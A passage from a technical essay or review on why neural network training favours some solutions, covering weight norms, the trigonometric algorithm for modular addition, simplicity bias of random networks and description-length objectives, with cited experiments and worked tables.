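Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, found a comparable effect on images. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, produced internal representations with fewer effective dimensions than AdamW or plain gradient descent from the same starting weights. Performance on the earlier tasks also fell less with Shampoo. The researchers tuned each optimizer separately, so some of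 the difference may come from other settings, such as the step size.

### When small weights predict the outcome

The prediction that training favours small weights works best for a small classifier trained with moderate weight decay long after it has fitted its data, on a task where the general method and memorization differ clearly in efficiency. Comparing the norms the two solutions need then shows which one training should favour, and roughly the dataset size at which that should change. Without weight decay, the total norm is a poor guide. In classification, the score per unit of norm is a better one, if training runs long enough and the norm matches the optimizer. With squared error, the result can depend on the starting weights or, as in matrix completion, on rank.

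Large language models are further from the best case. Most use layer normalization, which can cancel a change in weight size before it reaches the output. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, it broke the link between the total norm and the time to grok, and only the norm of the output layer was still consistent at the switch. Many large models are also trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Shuo Xie and Zhiyuan Li showed in 2024 that where AdamW converges, the solution meets the conditions for the lowest loss under a cap on the largest single weight, which is a different constraint from a small sum of squares. Varma and colleagues also used AdamW in their experiments.

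Varma and colleagues also point out that a realistic model needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. No single circuit predicts the training data correctly on its own, so it's no longer clear how to define a circuit's efficiency.

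## Why do small networks do modular addition with trigonometry?

The algorithm that small networks use for modular addition is one of the best understood learned algorithms, so this task allows a comparison on all four measures. The task is again to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and find the remainder after dividing by 113 (the modulus), which gives 12,769 possible pairs. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position. It gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers.

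### A table, a subtraction and a circle

The first solution is a table. Each answer fits in 7 bits, so the table takes 12,769 × 7 = 89,383 bits.

The second solution, the one a programmer would write, adds the numbers in binary and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. The addition takes 32 logic gates, the subtraction at most 40, and choosing between the two results about 22, so fewer than a hundred gates are enough. Recording a gate's type and its two inputs takes about 16 bits, so the whole circuit takes about 1,500 bits.

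The third solution places the numbers at equal intervals around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn drops out just as 113 does. With modulus 5, the numbers 3 and 4 sit at 216° and 288°. These add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2. A network can do this by storing the sine and cosine of each angle and combining them with the standard identities:

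cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2π(7 − c)/5), which is largest where c matches the sum:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With modulus 113 the points on the circle are much closer together. The right answer still scores 1, but its neighbors score 0.9985, only 0.0015 less. Using several circles with different frequencies widens this gap. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so counting from 0 to 112 goes around the circle k times. The wrong answers that score closest to 1 are different at each frequency. At frequency 14 they are 8 away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn. At frequency 41 they are 11 away. If you add up the scores for the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the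 right answer gets 5 and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

### How researchers found it

Those five frequencies come from a real network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs and worked out its algorithm from the weights. They first noticed that the network's internal values rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. Using the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, they found that only a handful of the 56 possible frequencies mattered.

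The weights that turn hidden units into scores could have combined up to 113 independent patterns, but they combined only about ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also found the trigonometric identities in the hidden layer. For example, the quantity expected to be a multiple of cos(x + y) at frequency 14 was 44.6 cos x cos y − 43.6 sin x sin y.

They then kept only those ten patterns in the hidden layer, which halved the loss. Removing the ten patterns instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). This is strong evidence that the network used the method and that the waves weren't a by-product of something else.

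The method also appears outside transformers that read symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that received the numbers as pictures.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Multiplying sines and cosines is awkward for a network built from ReLU units, which can only cut off negative values. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described a variant, Pizza, that avoids the multiplication, and called the original method Clock. Pizza averages the two points on the circle. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, and doubling that angle gives the sum. Absolute values are enough for the doubling, and ReLU units compute those easily. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the resulting score at frequency k is

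|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus. The first factor is a weakness. If the two points are almost opposite each other, their average is close to the center and the score nearly vanishes. With modulus 5, the factor for the pair 0 and 2 is only 0.31 at frequency 1, but 0.81 at frequency 2. So combining frequencies also covers the pairs that a single circle handles badly.

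He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out what a whole layer of such units computes. Each hidden unit in their networks had one frequency, and the starting points of the units' waves were evenly spread. For units that square their input, most of the unwanted terms then cancel. Up to a common factor, the score for c is −1, plus p/2 if c is the right answer, plus p/4 if c is the remainder of 2a divided by p, and plus p/4 if c is the remainder of 2b divided by p. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer, 2, scores 1.5, the false peaks at 1 and 3 score 0.25, and 0 and 4 score −1.

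They also trained a network with ReLU units and replaced the ReLU with other activation functions after training. The network still got every answer right with x² or |x|, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for their modulus of 23. The method evidently needs only the even part of the activation function, which is the part that is the same for x and −x.

Researchers dispute whether Clock and Pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks. Some had ordinary attention, which supposedly leads to Clock, and others had fixed, uniform attention, which leads to Pizza. In both kinds, the inputs to the hidden units of one frequency lay almost entirely on a flat disc, as they would if the network had simply added the two points. The same was true of the Clock and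 Pizza networks that the original researchers published. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude that Clock doesn't arise naturally. Their conclusion mostly changes the account of where in the network the multiplication happens. The results of Nanda and colleagues' interventions on the hidden layer and the scores hold up either way.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and argue that all these networks share one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it can only be 10. The modulus 113 is prime and has no such factors, but each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way. Frequency 14 narrows it to a run of numbers eight apart, frequency 41 to a run of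 numbers eleven apart, and the right answer is the number that all the runs share.

They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies at least a 50% chance that, with four random frequencies, every wrong answer scores at least 10% below the right one. The number of frequencies also grew logarithmically in trained transformers and in fully connected networks that learn their own input vectors. I find the shared template convincing as a description, but it is loose enough to cover both networks with three frequencies and networks with fifty-six, which use very different amounts of computation.

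### Which solution is cheapest?

How the three methods rank by amount of computation depends on the machine. On a computer with random-access memory, the table takes one lookup and the subtraction method takes about three operations. The trigonometric method with five frequencies takes 1,150 multiplications, nearly all of them to score the 113 answers. It would also need the most gates of the three if built as a circuit, since each eight-bit multiplication takes roughly 320 gates.

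With one-hot inputs, the first layer of a neural network looks up stored values for each number, so the network doesn't have to compute cosines. It doesn't have to build numbers out of bits either. Rotations suit matrix multiplication well. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that shifting every number by the same amount multiplies each Fourier wave by a fixed factor. Carrying digits is harder for a shallow network, because each carry depends on the previous one and the network has few sequential steps.

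But a network can do the conditional subtraction without any carrying. Let the first hidden unit compute s = a + b, the second max(0, s − 112) and the third max(0, s − 113). The second minus the third is 0 as long as s is at most 112, and 1 from 113 onwards. The remainder is therefore

r = s − 113 × (second − third)

and giving each answer c the score 2rc − c² puts c = r ahead by 1. So three hidden units are enough for the whole task. What makes this solution expensive is the size of its weights. The output has to jump from one end of its range to the other between s = 112 and s = 113, and a single number has to separate 113 answers.

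The table below compares explicit versions of the three solutions. The weight norms are for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, leaving out bias terms, when the right answer scores 1 higher than the next-best answer.

| | Table | Conditional subtraction | Trigonometric method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 89,000 bits | At most 1,500 bits | A short formula, plus about 30 bits for five frequencies |
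| Parts in a logic circuit | About 89,000 selectors | Fewer than 100 gates | Several hundred thousand gates |
| Hidden units | 12,769 | 3 | Usually hundreds |
| Squared weight norm | About 36,000 | About 150 million | About 1,800 |
| Training steps in Nanda and colleagues' network | About 1,400 | Never seen | About 10,000 |

The norm given for the trigonometric solution assumes that the network uses all 56 frequencies. A more efficient version of the table might need smaller weights. The 1,400 steps are for memorizing the training pairs, and a network that has memorized them doesn't literally contain a table. At that stage, He and colleagues found that the network contained a noisy mixture of frequencies and also gave the right answer for pairs whose reversed versions were in the training data.

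Weight norm is the only measure on which the trigonometric method beats every alternative. Of the solutions that work on every pair, the trigonometric method is also the only one that training is known to find. If training favored solutions with fewer gates or hidden units, it should have found the subtraction method.

Description length needs more care, because one-hot inputs don't encode the order of the numbers, such as the fact that 57 comes after 56. If someone renamed the 113 numbers using a secret code, training from random weights would go exactly as before, apart from the order in which the weights are stored. A binary adder would first have to undo the code, and the code takes about 600 bits to write down. So at least this part of the description length doesn't affect training.

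Multiplication modulo 113 illustrates the same point. It takes many more gates than addition, but *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that the 112 non-zero numbers form a single cycle under multiplication. Multiplying two of them is equivalent to adding their positions in the cycle modulo 112, so the same Fourier method applies.

### Fourier waves have the largest margin

The norm advantage is the basis of the most precise explanation. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. If a unit has the weights u_a for the first number, v_b for the second and w_c for the answers, it adds (u_a + v_b)² · w_c to the score of c. They prove that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) units, or 448 for p = 113, and the training data contains every pair, all networks with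 the largest possible margin have two properties:

- Each unit's weights are pure waves of a single frequency.
- Every frequency appears in at least one unit.

The margin is again the smallest lead when the size of the weights is fixed. In the proof, that size is the sum of the cubes of the units' norms, which matches how scores grow in these networks.

The first property comes from a product. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, the lead that a unit contributes is proportional to

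sum over frequencies j ≠ 0 of û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j)

where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in the weights u, and likewise for v and w. Since the norm limits the sum of the squared strengths, it pays to concentrate them. If a unit divides its budget equally between two frequencies, each of the three strengths falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.8. Two such products add up to only 71% of the original. The second property is needed because the margin depends on the worst case, and a network that left out a frequency would have a smaller lead on some near miss.

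Morwani and colleagues also wrote the full table into the same kind of network, using two units per pair, or 25,538 units for p = 113. This network gets every answer right without any special frequencies. When the weights in each unit are balanced as well as possible, the trigonometric solution has about 7.6 times the table's lead for the same size of weights. A table that stores fewer pairs needs smaller weights for the same lead, and at about 1,700 pairs it matches the trigonometric solution. That number is within the range of critical dataset sizes that Varma and colleagues measured, but they used transformers and a different norm, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

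*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the analysis to sums of more than two numbers. In experiments with ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, about 90% of a typical unit's strength is in one frequency, which is close to the prediction.

The theorem describes the best possible weights. An earlier result connects it to training by showing that the weights with the lowest loss approach the largest margin as the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero. Gradient descent may still not find those weights. The prediction that every frequency appears also fails for Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used five of 56. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer used all the frequencies. Adding another layer, or letting the network learn its own input vectors, reduced the number to a handful, and they don't know why.

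### Frequencies that start ahead

The other explanation follows training from the beginning. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. He et al. show that when these weights are small, the frequencies in each hidden unit at first grow independently. A frequency grows faster the stronger it already is and the better its waves in the two layers line up. Training gradually aligns the waves, and the frequency with the strongest and best-aligned start comes to dominate the unit.

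A small head start is enough for one frequency to dominate because growth accelerates. Suppose two frequencies start at strengths 0.02 and 0.01, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its strength. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has only reached 0.02.

On this account, the network's frequencies depend on its random initialization, which makes learnability the relevant measure. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyzes inputs that aren't one-hot and finds that networks learn the frequencies in order of their strength in the input encoding. But it is still hard to predict which frequencies a network will learn under a given training procedure, and *Math for AI safety* lists finding the probability of each possible set of frequencies, for a given network width and strength of weight decay, as an open problem.

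Both explanations predict units with a single frequency because both involve the same product of three strengths, which appears in the margin proof and in the slope of the loss early in training. Finding such units in a trained network therefore can't settle whether weight norm or learnability is responsible.

### An experiment that could separate them

The number of frequencies is more informative. One could start a wide network of squaring units with ten frequencies much stronger than the other 46, then train it on all the pairs with a very weak penalty on weight size. If the initial strengths decide the outcome, the network should keep only those ten. If training reaches the largest margin, the other 46 should eventually grow too. The run would have to be long because margins can improve extremely slowly.

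A second test would start training from the table that Morwani and colleagues wrote into their network, with a little noise added. If the network switched to Fourier waves, that would show that training can move toward a larger margin even from an unusual starting point. If the network kept the table, the usual random start would have to be part of the explanation. The change could be tracked with a measure from *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), the share of the variation in the hidden units that depends only on a + b.

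In the closest existing experiment, Sager and colleagues changed the learning rule to equalize the gradients across neurons. The networks' accuracy then depended on more frequencies than in ordinary networks, so the learning rule influences which version of the method a network learns. The experiment doesn't show why both versions were trigonometric, because the networks started from random weights under both rules and both solutions may have had large margins.

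## Does training find the shortest description of the data?

Nobody has seen training find the hundred-gate adder for modular addition, although a short list of gates describes it fully. Networks might still favor solutions with short descriptions, if the descriptions are written in a code better suited to networks than logic gates are.

Such a preference would explain much of why networks generalize. In any fixed code, at most 2^L networks have descriptions of L bits. A network that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs gets all of n random examples right with probability below 0.95ⁿ. With L = 1,000 and 14,000 examples, the chance that even one such network fits all the examples is under 1%. So a network with a 1,000-bit description that fits the examples almost certainly has an error rate below 5%, however many weights it has. This argument doesn't explain how training would find that network.

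### What random weights compute

A single neuron can read seven bits and output 1 if w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If each weight is drawn independently and is equally likely to be positive or negative, there is a 1 in 128 chance that none is positive, in which case the neuron outputs 0 on all 128 possible inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ functions from seven bits to one, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so picking one uniformly at random would almost never produce this one.

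Random weights produce the constant function so often because only seven signs have to be right, and the sizes of the weights don't matter. In a network large enough to compute an irregular function, many weights must match one another closely to produce it, and few random settings meet that condition. Random computer programs behave the same way. If the first 20 bits of a program determine its output and the machine ignores the rest, about one random program in a million produces that output. In general, random bits produce an object x with a probability of roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity.

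In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether whole networks follow this pattern. Their network took seven bits as input and had ten layers of 40 units. They drew its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw computed. They measured a function's complexity by writing its outputs for all 128 possible inputs as a string and applying a Lempel-Ziv measure, which looks for repeated patterns much as a zip program does. With random weights of moderate size, a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity.

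The rate of this decline matters because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit. If each function's probability halves with each bit, every level of complexity gets the same total probability. If the bias were slightly weaker, with the probability falling by a factor of 2^0.9 per bit, functions 100 bits more complex would be about a thousand times as likely in total.

Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias because their network used tanh units, which squash large values towards +1 or −1. When the random weights have a standard deviation of 1, similar inputs stay fairly similar as they pass through the layers, which physicists call the ordered regime. With a standard deviation of 8, each layer drives similar inputs apart, and after ten layers the outputs look scrambled. This is the chaotic regime. Even there, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the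 average function. But 10²⁵ is only about 2⁸³, too small to outweigh the growth in the number of functions, which reaches 2¹²⁸.

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the other half. The ordered network made far fewer errors than the chaotic one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Both had the same architecture and training procedure, so the difference on simple targets came from the size of their starting weights.

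Another test excluded every learned function above a complexity limit. Raising the limit made a learner with no bias steadily worse but hardly affected the ordered network. The ordered network never produced a function above about 70 bits in 10,000 samples, while the chaotic network never produced one below about 70 bits.

### From random networks to trained ones

Suppose someone keeps drawing random weights and throws away every network that gets a training example wrong. The data removes some functions from the running but doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain. This is Bayesian learning with the random network as the prior. Mingard and colleagues used it to predict how complex the learned function would be:

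P(K | data) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K. The second factor is the probability that a function of that complexity gets all m random examples right, where ε(K) is the error rate of the few best functions of that complexity. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs gets all 64 of 64 random examples right about once in 850 attempts.

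The formula doesn't refer to gradient descent, but it reproduced the main features of the distribution found by training 1,000 networks, for several targets and training set sizes. On this evidence, gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find the kind of network that random guessing would eventually find.

Mingard and colleagues recorded each function as soon as the network got every training example right, so the result doesn't cover longer training. They couldn't calculate the prediction for real images, but they found that larger starting weights and more layers, which both make a network more chaotic, made it worse at recognizing digits and objects in images it hadn't seen.

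Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, directly compared random guessing with gradient descent on images. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and the smallest network had 75,958 weights. Blind guessing would never find a setting that fits hundreds of images, so they used an algorithm from statistical physics. It moves between weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and it avoids levels of accuracy it has already visited often. This leads it to rare settings and gives an estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Some runs of the algorithm took more than three weeks.

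The table shows the smallest network's test accuracy on handwritten digits, where chance is 10%. All the random settings fit the training images perfectly.

| Training images | Typical random setting that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Random settings do much better than chance, so the architecture has a bias before any training. Gradient descent adds a further advantage, but Pakman and colleagues emphasize that this advantage shrinks with more data, from 30 percentage points to 13.5. They use this to reconcile two earlier results. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found gradient descent clearly better with up to 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues found random settings about as good with much larger datasets.

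The trend is less clear when measured in errors. With 30 digits, the random settings made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600, 2.2 times as many. On pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It is therefore too early to assume that the advantage disappears with enough data. Networks with ordinary weights may also behave differently.

### Simple in which code?

The formula that links probability to complexity gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, so complex functions have to be rare, but some simple functions are rare too. One line of code can compute the parity of a long string, yet Kövér and colleagues' theorem about sensitivity implies that random transformers almost never compute it when the string is long enough. Random networks tend to compute functions that have a short description in the network's own code, and parity has a long one.

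Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that weighs programs by their length. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, so any predictor that can be run must use a computable measure of length instead. Mingard and colleagues' compressor is one such measure. They report that other measures give similar results, but they observed this in small Boolean functions, and no theorem extends it to networks in general.

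Musat also finds no useful preference for short programs in looped transformers with random weights, even though these networks can in principle run any program and their smallest weight norm tracks Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the network grows wider without limit and its weights are drawn independently at random from the grid. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still produce a useful preference indirectly.

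### How precisely a solution fixes its weights

One can estimate a trained network's description length from how precisely its weights have to be set. For example, the two-weight network that learns from the input (1, 2) with the answer 5 has a squared error below a tolerance ε in a narrow strip along the line of perfect fits. The strip's width, and so its area within any bounded region, is proportional to √ε. A second example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 1, leaves only the weights (1, 2) as a perfect fit. The weights with a loss below ε then form an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε.

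In general, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of a solution's follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The strip has λ = 1/2 and the ellipse has λ = 1. Pointing out a region of volume V takes about log₂(1/V) bits, or λ · log₂(1/ε) plus a constant. With a tolerance of one millionth, that is about 10 bits for the strip and 20 for the ellipse, so the free direction saves 10 bits.

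The coefficient λ counts the weights that need to be set precisely, with each adding 1/2, so λ is d/2 when all d weights need precision. A weight that needs less precision adds less. For example, if the loss rises with the fourth power of the error in a weight, that weight adds only 1/4, because a small error barely raises the loss. Weights that can take any value, such as the outgoing weights of a unit that never switches on, add nothing.

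Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected this quantity to two-part codes. They proved that a code exists whose length, beyond the unavoidable randomness in the data, grows as λ · log n with the number of examples n. The code gives shorter names to solutions that fill more of the weight space, which is the same preference that random weights have. A less formal argument gives the number of bits per weight that a network needs to stay within the tolerance:

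b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

They checked this on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (copies saved at many stages of training). For models of up to 6.9 billion weights, they rounded the weights to an evenly spaced grid and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a wide range of training stages, the precision required was almost linear in the estimated λ, and a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in the checkpoints they included in the fit.

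A rise of 0.5 in the loss is large, since in the usual units it lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40%. But Urdshals and colleagues got similar results with other tolerances. The estimates of λ are also uncertain because they depend on the settings of the method, which takes random steps around the trained weights and measures the average rise in loss. Nobody knows the true values for models of this size, so the match with compressibility is partly a test of the estimates.

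The coefficient rose and the models became harder to compress as training went on, so training wasn't shortening an initially long description, at least at these stages. A longer model can still make the total description shorter if it predicts the text better. Pythia's training text has about 300 billion tokens, so reducing the loss by a hundredth of a bit per token saves three billion bits, enough to offset three billion extra bits of weights. The experiment shows that the weights hold more and more information, but it can't show whether a shorter solution would have fit the text equally well.

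Another code avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver run the same training procedure from the same starting weights. The sender transmits one label at a time, encoded with the current network's predictions, and both sides then train on it. By the end, the receiver has the trained network as well as the labels. The regret is how many more bits this takes than encoding the same labels with the final network's predictions.

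*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. If a network guesses the first 1,000 yes-or-no labels and gets nearly all the later ones right, its weights can be described in at most about 1,000 bits. This bound applies to a code that assigns short descriptions to weights that the training procedure is likely to produce from the given inputs. Fast learning therefore guarantees a short description in that code, but a short description in some other code doesn't guarantee fast learning, as parity on ten unknown bits shows.

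### Training as a search for programs

In his January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman proposed that gradient descent performs a feasible search for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a computation built from small pieces that each take only a few inputs. The architecture is then like a blank configurable logic chip, and the weights are its configuration.

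His main evidence is that researchers who look inside networks often find such pieces. Besides the trigonometric method for addition, he describes the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues traced its car detector to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Those depend on detectors for curves and edges, which the network reuses for other objects.

The hypothesis would also explain why an image classifier generalizes well from real labels even though it can memorize random labels just as completely. Its capacity alone can't explain this. A search biased toward simple programs would find a short rule for the real labels and memorize the random ones, because no short rule exists for them. Adding weights would enlarge the search without biasing it toward memorization.

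Furman admits that clean examples are rare. He compares the difficulty to an experiment in which researchers used neuroscience methods to study an old games processor. They measured its transistors and disabled them one at a time, but couldn't work out how it ran the games, even though it was running programs. The comparison is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a readable network supports the hypothesis and an unreadable one doesn't count against it, a real test needs evidence other than readability.

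He also sets out two problems for the hypothesis. The first is how a network with continuous weights represents a discrete program. If program A is program B with an extra subroutine, one can smoothly change the weights of a network that runs A until it runs B. The network's behavior also changes smoothly, so there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. Furman suspects that redundant weights are part of the answer. A network with a dead unit acts like a smaller network, so changing the weights can change the program's effective size.

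Gradient descent only uses the slope of the loss, so it isn't clear how its search could respond to the length of a program. It also finishes in a reasonable time, while every known general search for short programs takes exponentially long. His tentative answer is that simple programs may lie on the path to more complex ones, so training can build on what it has already learned. Staircase functions are a proven case of this.

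If training builds programs step by step, it will miss short programs that have no useful intermediate stages. In the discussion below the essay, Furman agrees that parity and pseudorandom functions are easy for an ideal Bayesian learner and hard for gradient descent. The plausible version of his claim is therefore that training finds simple programs it can reach in stages, which may not include the shortest one.

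### Perfect networks that training leaves

Training can miss the shortest program because the objective gives another solution a better score, or because the optimizer fails to reach the solution with the best score. Researchers who already have a correct solution can tell which happened. The objective is the problem if training starts from that solution and moves to a worse one, and the optimizer is the problem if the known solution scores much better than anything training finds from random weights.

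Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, collected perfect recurrent networks for six small artificial languages. They built some by hand and took others from earlier searches. A network is perfect if it assigns every possible next symbol its true probability, which is stricter than picking the most likely symbol.

One of the languages, Dyck-1, consists of strings of matched brackets. The next symbol is an opening bracket with probability 1/3. Otherwise it is a closing bracket if any bracket is still open, and the end of the string if none is. A perfect predictor therefore only has to count the open brackets. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, so the network also has to remember the order of the open ones.

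Abudy and colleagues measured a network's description length by listing its units and connections and writing each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.02234 has a longer description than 1/10 because it equals 1,117/50,000. Their objective is the total length of a two-part code for the network and the training strings. They compared this objective with three alternatives, including the L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights and the usual basis of weight decay.

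In the main experiment, a genetic algorithm made random changes to a population of networks and kept those with better scores. The initial population included one perfect network. The table's last column shows how many more bits the final network needed for the test strings than a perfect predictor would.

| Network | Bits for the network | Bits for the training strings | Total | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
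| Dyck-1, perfect | 113 | 1,544 | 1,657 | 0.0% |
| Dyck-1, chosen by description length | 113 | 1,544 | 1,657 | 0.1% |
| Dyck-1, chosen with L2 penalty | 1,140 | 1,479 | 2,619 | 10.7% |
| Dyck-2, perfect | 579 | 2,122 | 2,701 | 0.0% |
| Dyck-2, chosen by description length | 327 | 2,130 | 2,457 | 2.0% |
| Dyck-2, chosen with L2 penalty | 2,248 | 1,997 | 4,245 | 21.3% |

On Dyck-1, the L2 penalty let the network add about 1,000 bits of structure to save 65 bits on the training strings. The saving came from chance patterns in that sample, and the network did worse on new strings. It gave zero probability to some symbols that do occur, which would have made its test loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with a tiny positive probability, so the 10.7% gap depends partly on the value they chose.

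The description-length objective kept the perfect Dyck-1 network, but this result is weaker than it looks because an earlier genetic search had already selected that network using the same objective.

On Dyck-2, a smaller network that was slightly wrong gave a shorter total description than a perfect one. The network itself took 252 fewer bits to describe, and the training strings took only 9 more. Another run found a perfect network of 490 bits, but its total was still longer. If the number of extra bits per string stayed the same, it would take nearly 20 times as much data for that perfect network to give the shorter total. The shortest description of a limited sample can therefore be an approximation, even when the true rule is simple.

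Gradient descent can't follow this objective, because the length of a weight written as a fraction jumps when the weight changes slightly. The genetic searches ran on 252 processor cores for up to two days, while the gradient descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. In the gradient descent experiments, Abudy and colleagues started from perfect or nearly perfect weights for three of the languages and trained with an L1 penalty (on the absolute values of the weights), an L2 penalty or no penalty.

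On Dyck-1, training with the L2 penalty raised the description length from about 148 bits to 4,874, and the test gap from 0.8% to 4.4%. Training without a penalty raised the description length about as much, to 4,876 bits, because almost any small change to a weight turns a simple fraction into a long one. The loss is a better measure of the penalty's effect, as the test gap was only 1.0% without the penalty. The penalized network became worse even on its training strings, so it wasn't overfitting. The penalty had pulled its weights away from the values that the computation needed.

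Any L2 penalty will move the weights at least slightly away from a perfect solution, because the slope of the loss there is close to zero while the slope of the penalty is proportional to each weight. How far the weights shrink depends on the strength of the penalty, and Abudy and colleagues report only one strength for gradient descent. Their experiment shows that the perfect network doesn't have the best score under this objective, but not that every strength of weight decay does as much harm.

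These results are compatible with Musat's theorem, which restricts weights to a grid of limited precision. Abudy and colleagues point out that a network could hide a whole dataset in the digits of a single small weight while barely increasing the norm. A weight on Musat's grid can't hold that much information. He proves that on this grid, as tasks get more complex, the network with the best score under a norm penalty of the right strength gives nearly optimal compression.

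### A better objective and the same optimizer

Shaw and colleagues designed a description-length objective for transformers that gradient descent can optimize. Each weight gets a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the description length of the weights is the divergence of these distributions from a prior that the sender and receiver share. A weight that can vary as freely as the prior allows takes no bits to describe, and halving its range adds roughly one bit. The description length therefore grows with the precision of the weights, as does the local learning coefficient.

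The prior is a mixture of several bell curves, and training adjusts it along with the weights. If the weights cluster around a few values, each curve can become a narrow peak, and describing a weight mostly means saying which peak it belongs to. With four equally common values, identifying the peak takes 2 bits.

Shaw and colleagues proved that, as the transformer's layers and memory grow, the best score under this kind of objective is at most a constant above that of the best program. In the proof, most of the weights act as an interpreter, and the program is stored in a series of trainable vectors placed before the input. All layers share the same weights, so a longer computation doesn't need a longer description. The constant includes the description length of the interpreter, which may exceed that of the whole program on a small task. The proof also doesn't show that training can reach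 the best score.

They tested the objective on the parity of an entire string. To get a known solution, they wrote a short symbolic program and compiled it into transformer weights. They then compared the resulting network with networks that started from random weights. All three networks in the table got every training example right.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
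|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data only | Not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The hand-built solution's total description length is about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network trained on the same objective. The objective therefore favors the hand-built solution, but the optimizer failed to find it. The true minimum may be even lower, because nobody has shown that 870 bits is the least a transformer needs for this task.

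Shaw and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained a small two-layer network to copy its input, so the difficulty of learning parity by gradient descent may not explain the failure. Random starting weights again led to a much worse score than weights set by hand. The researchers found that the prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, while the hand-built solution had several narrow ones. The optimizer probably gets stuck because random starting weights have no clusters, so one broad peak describes them best at first, and that peak then doesn't push the weights to form clusters.

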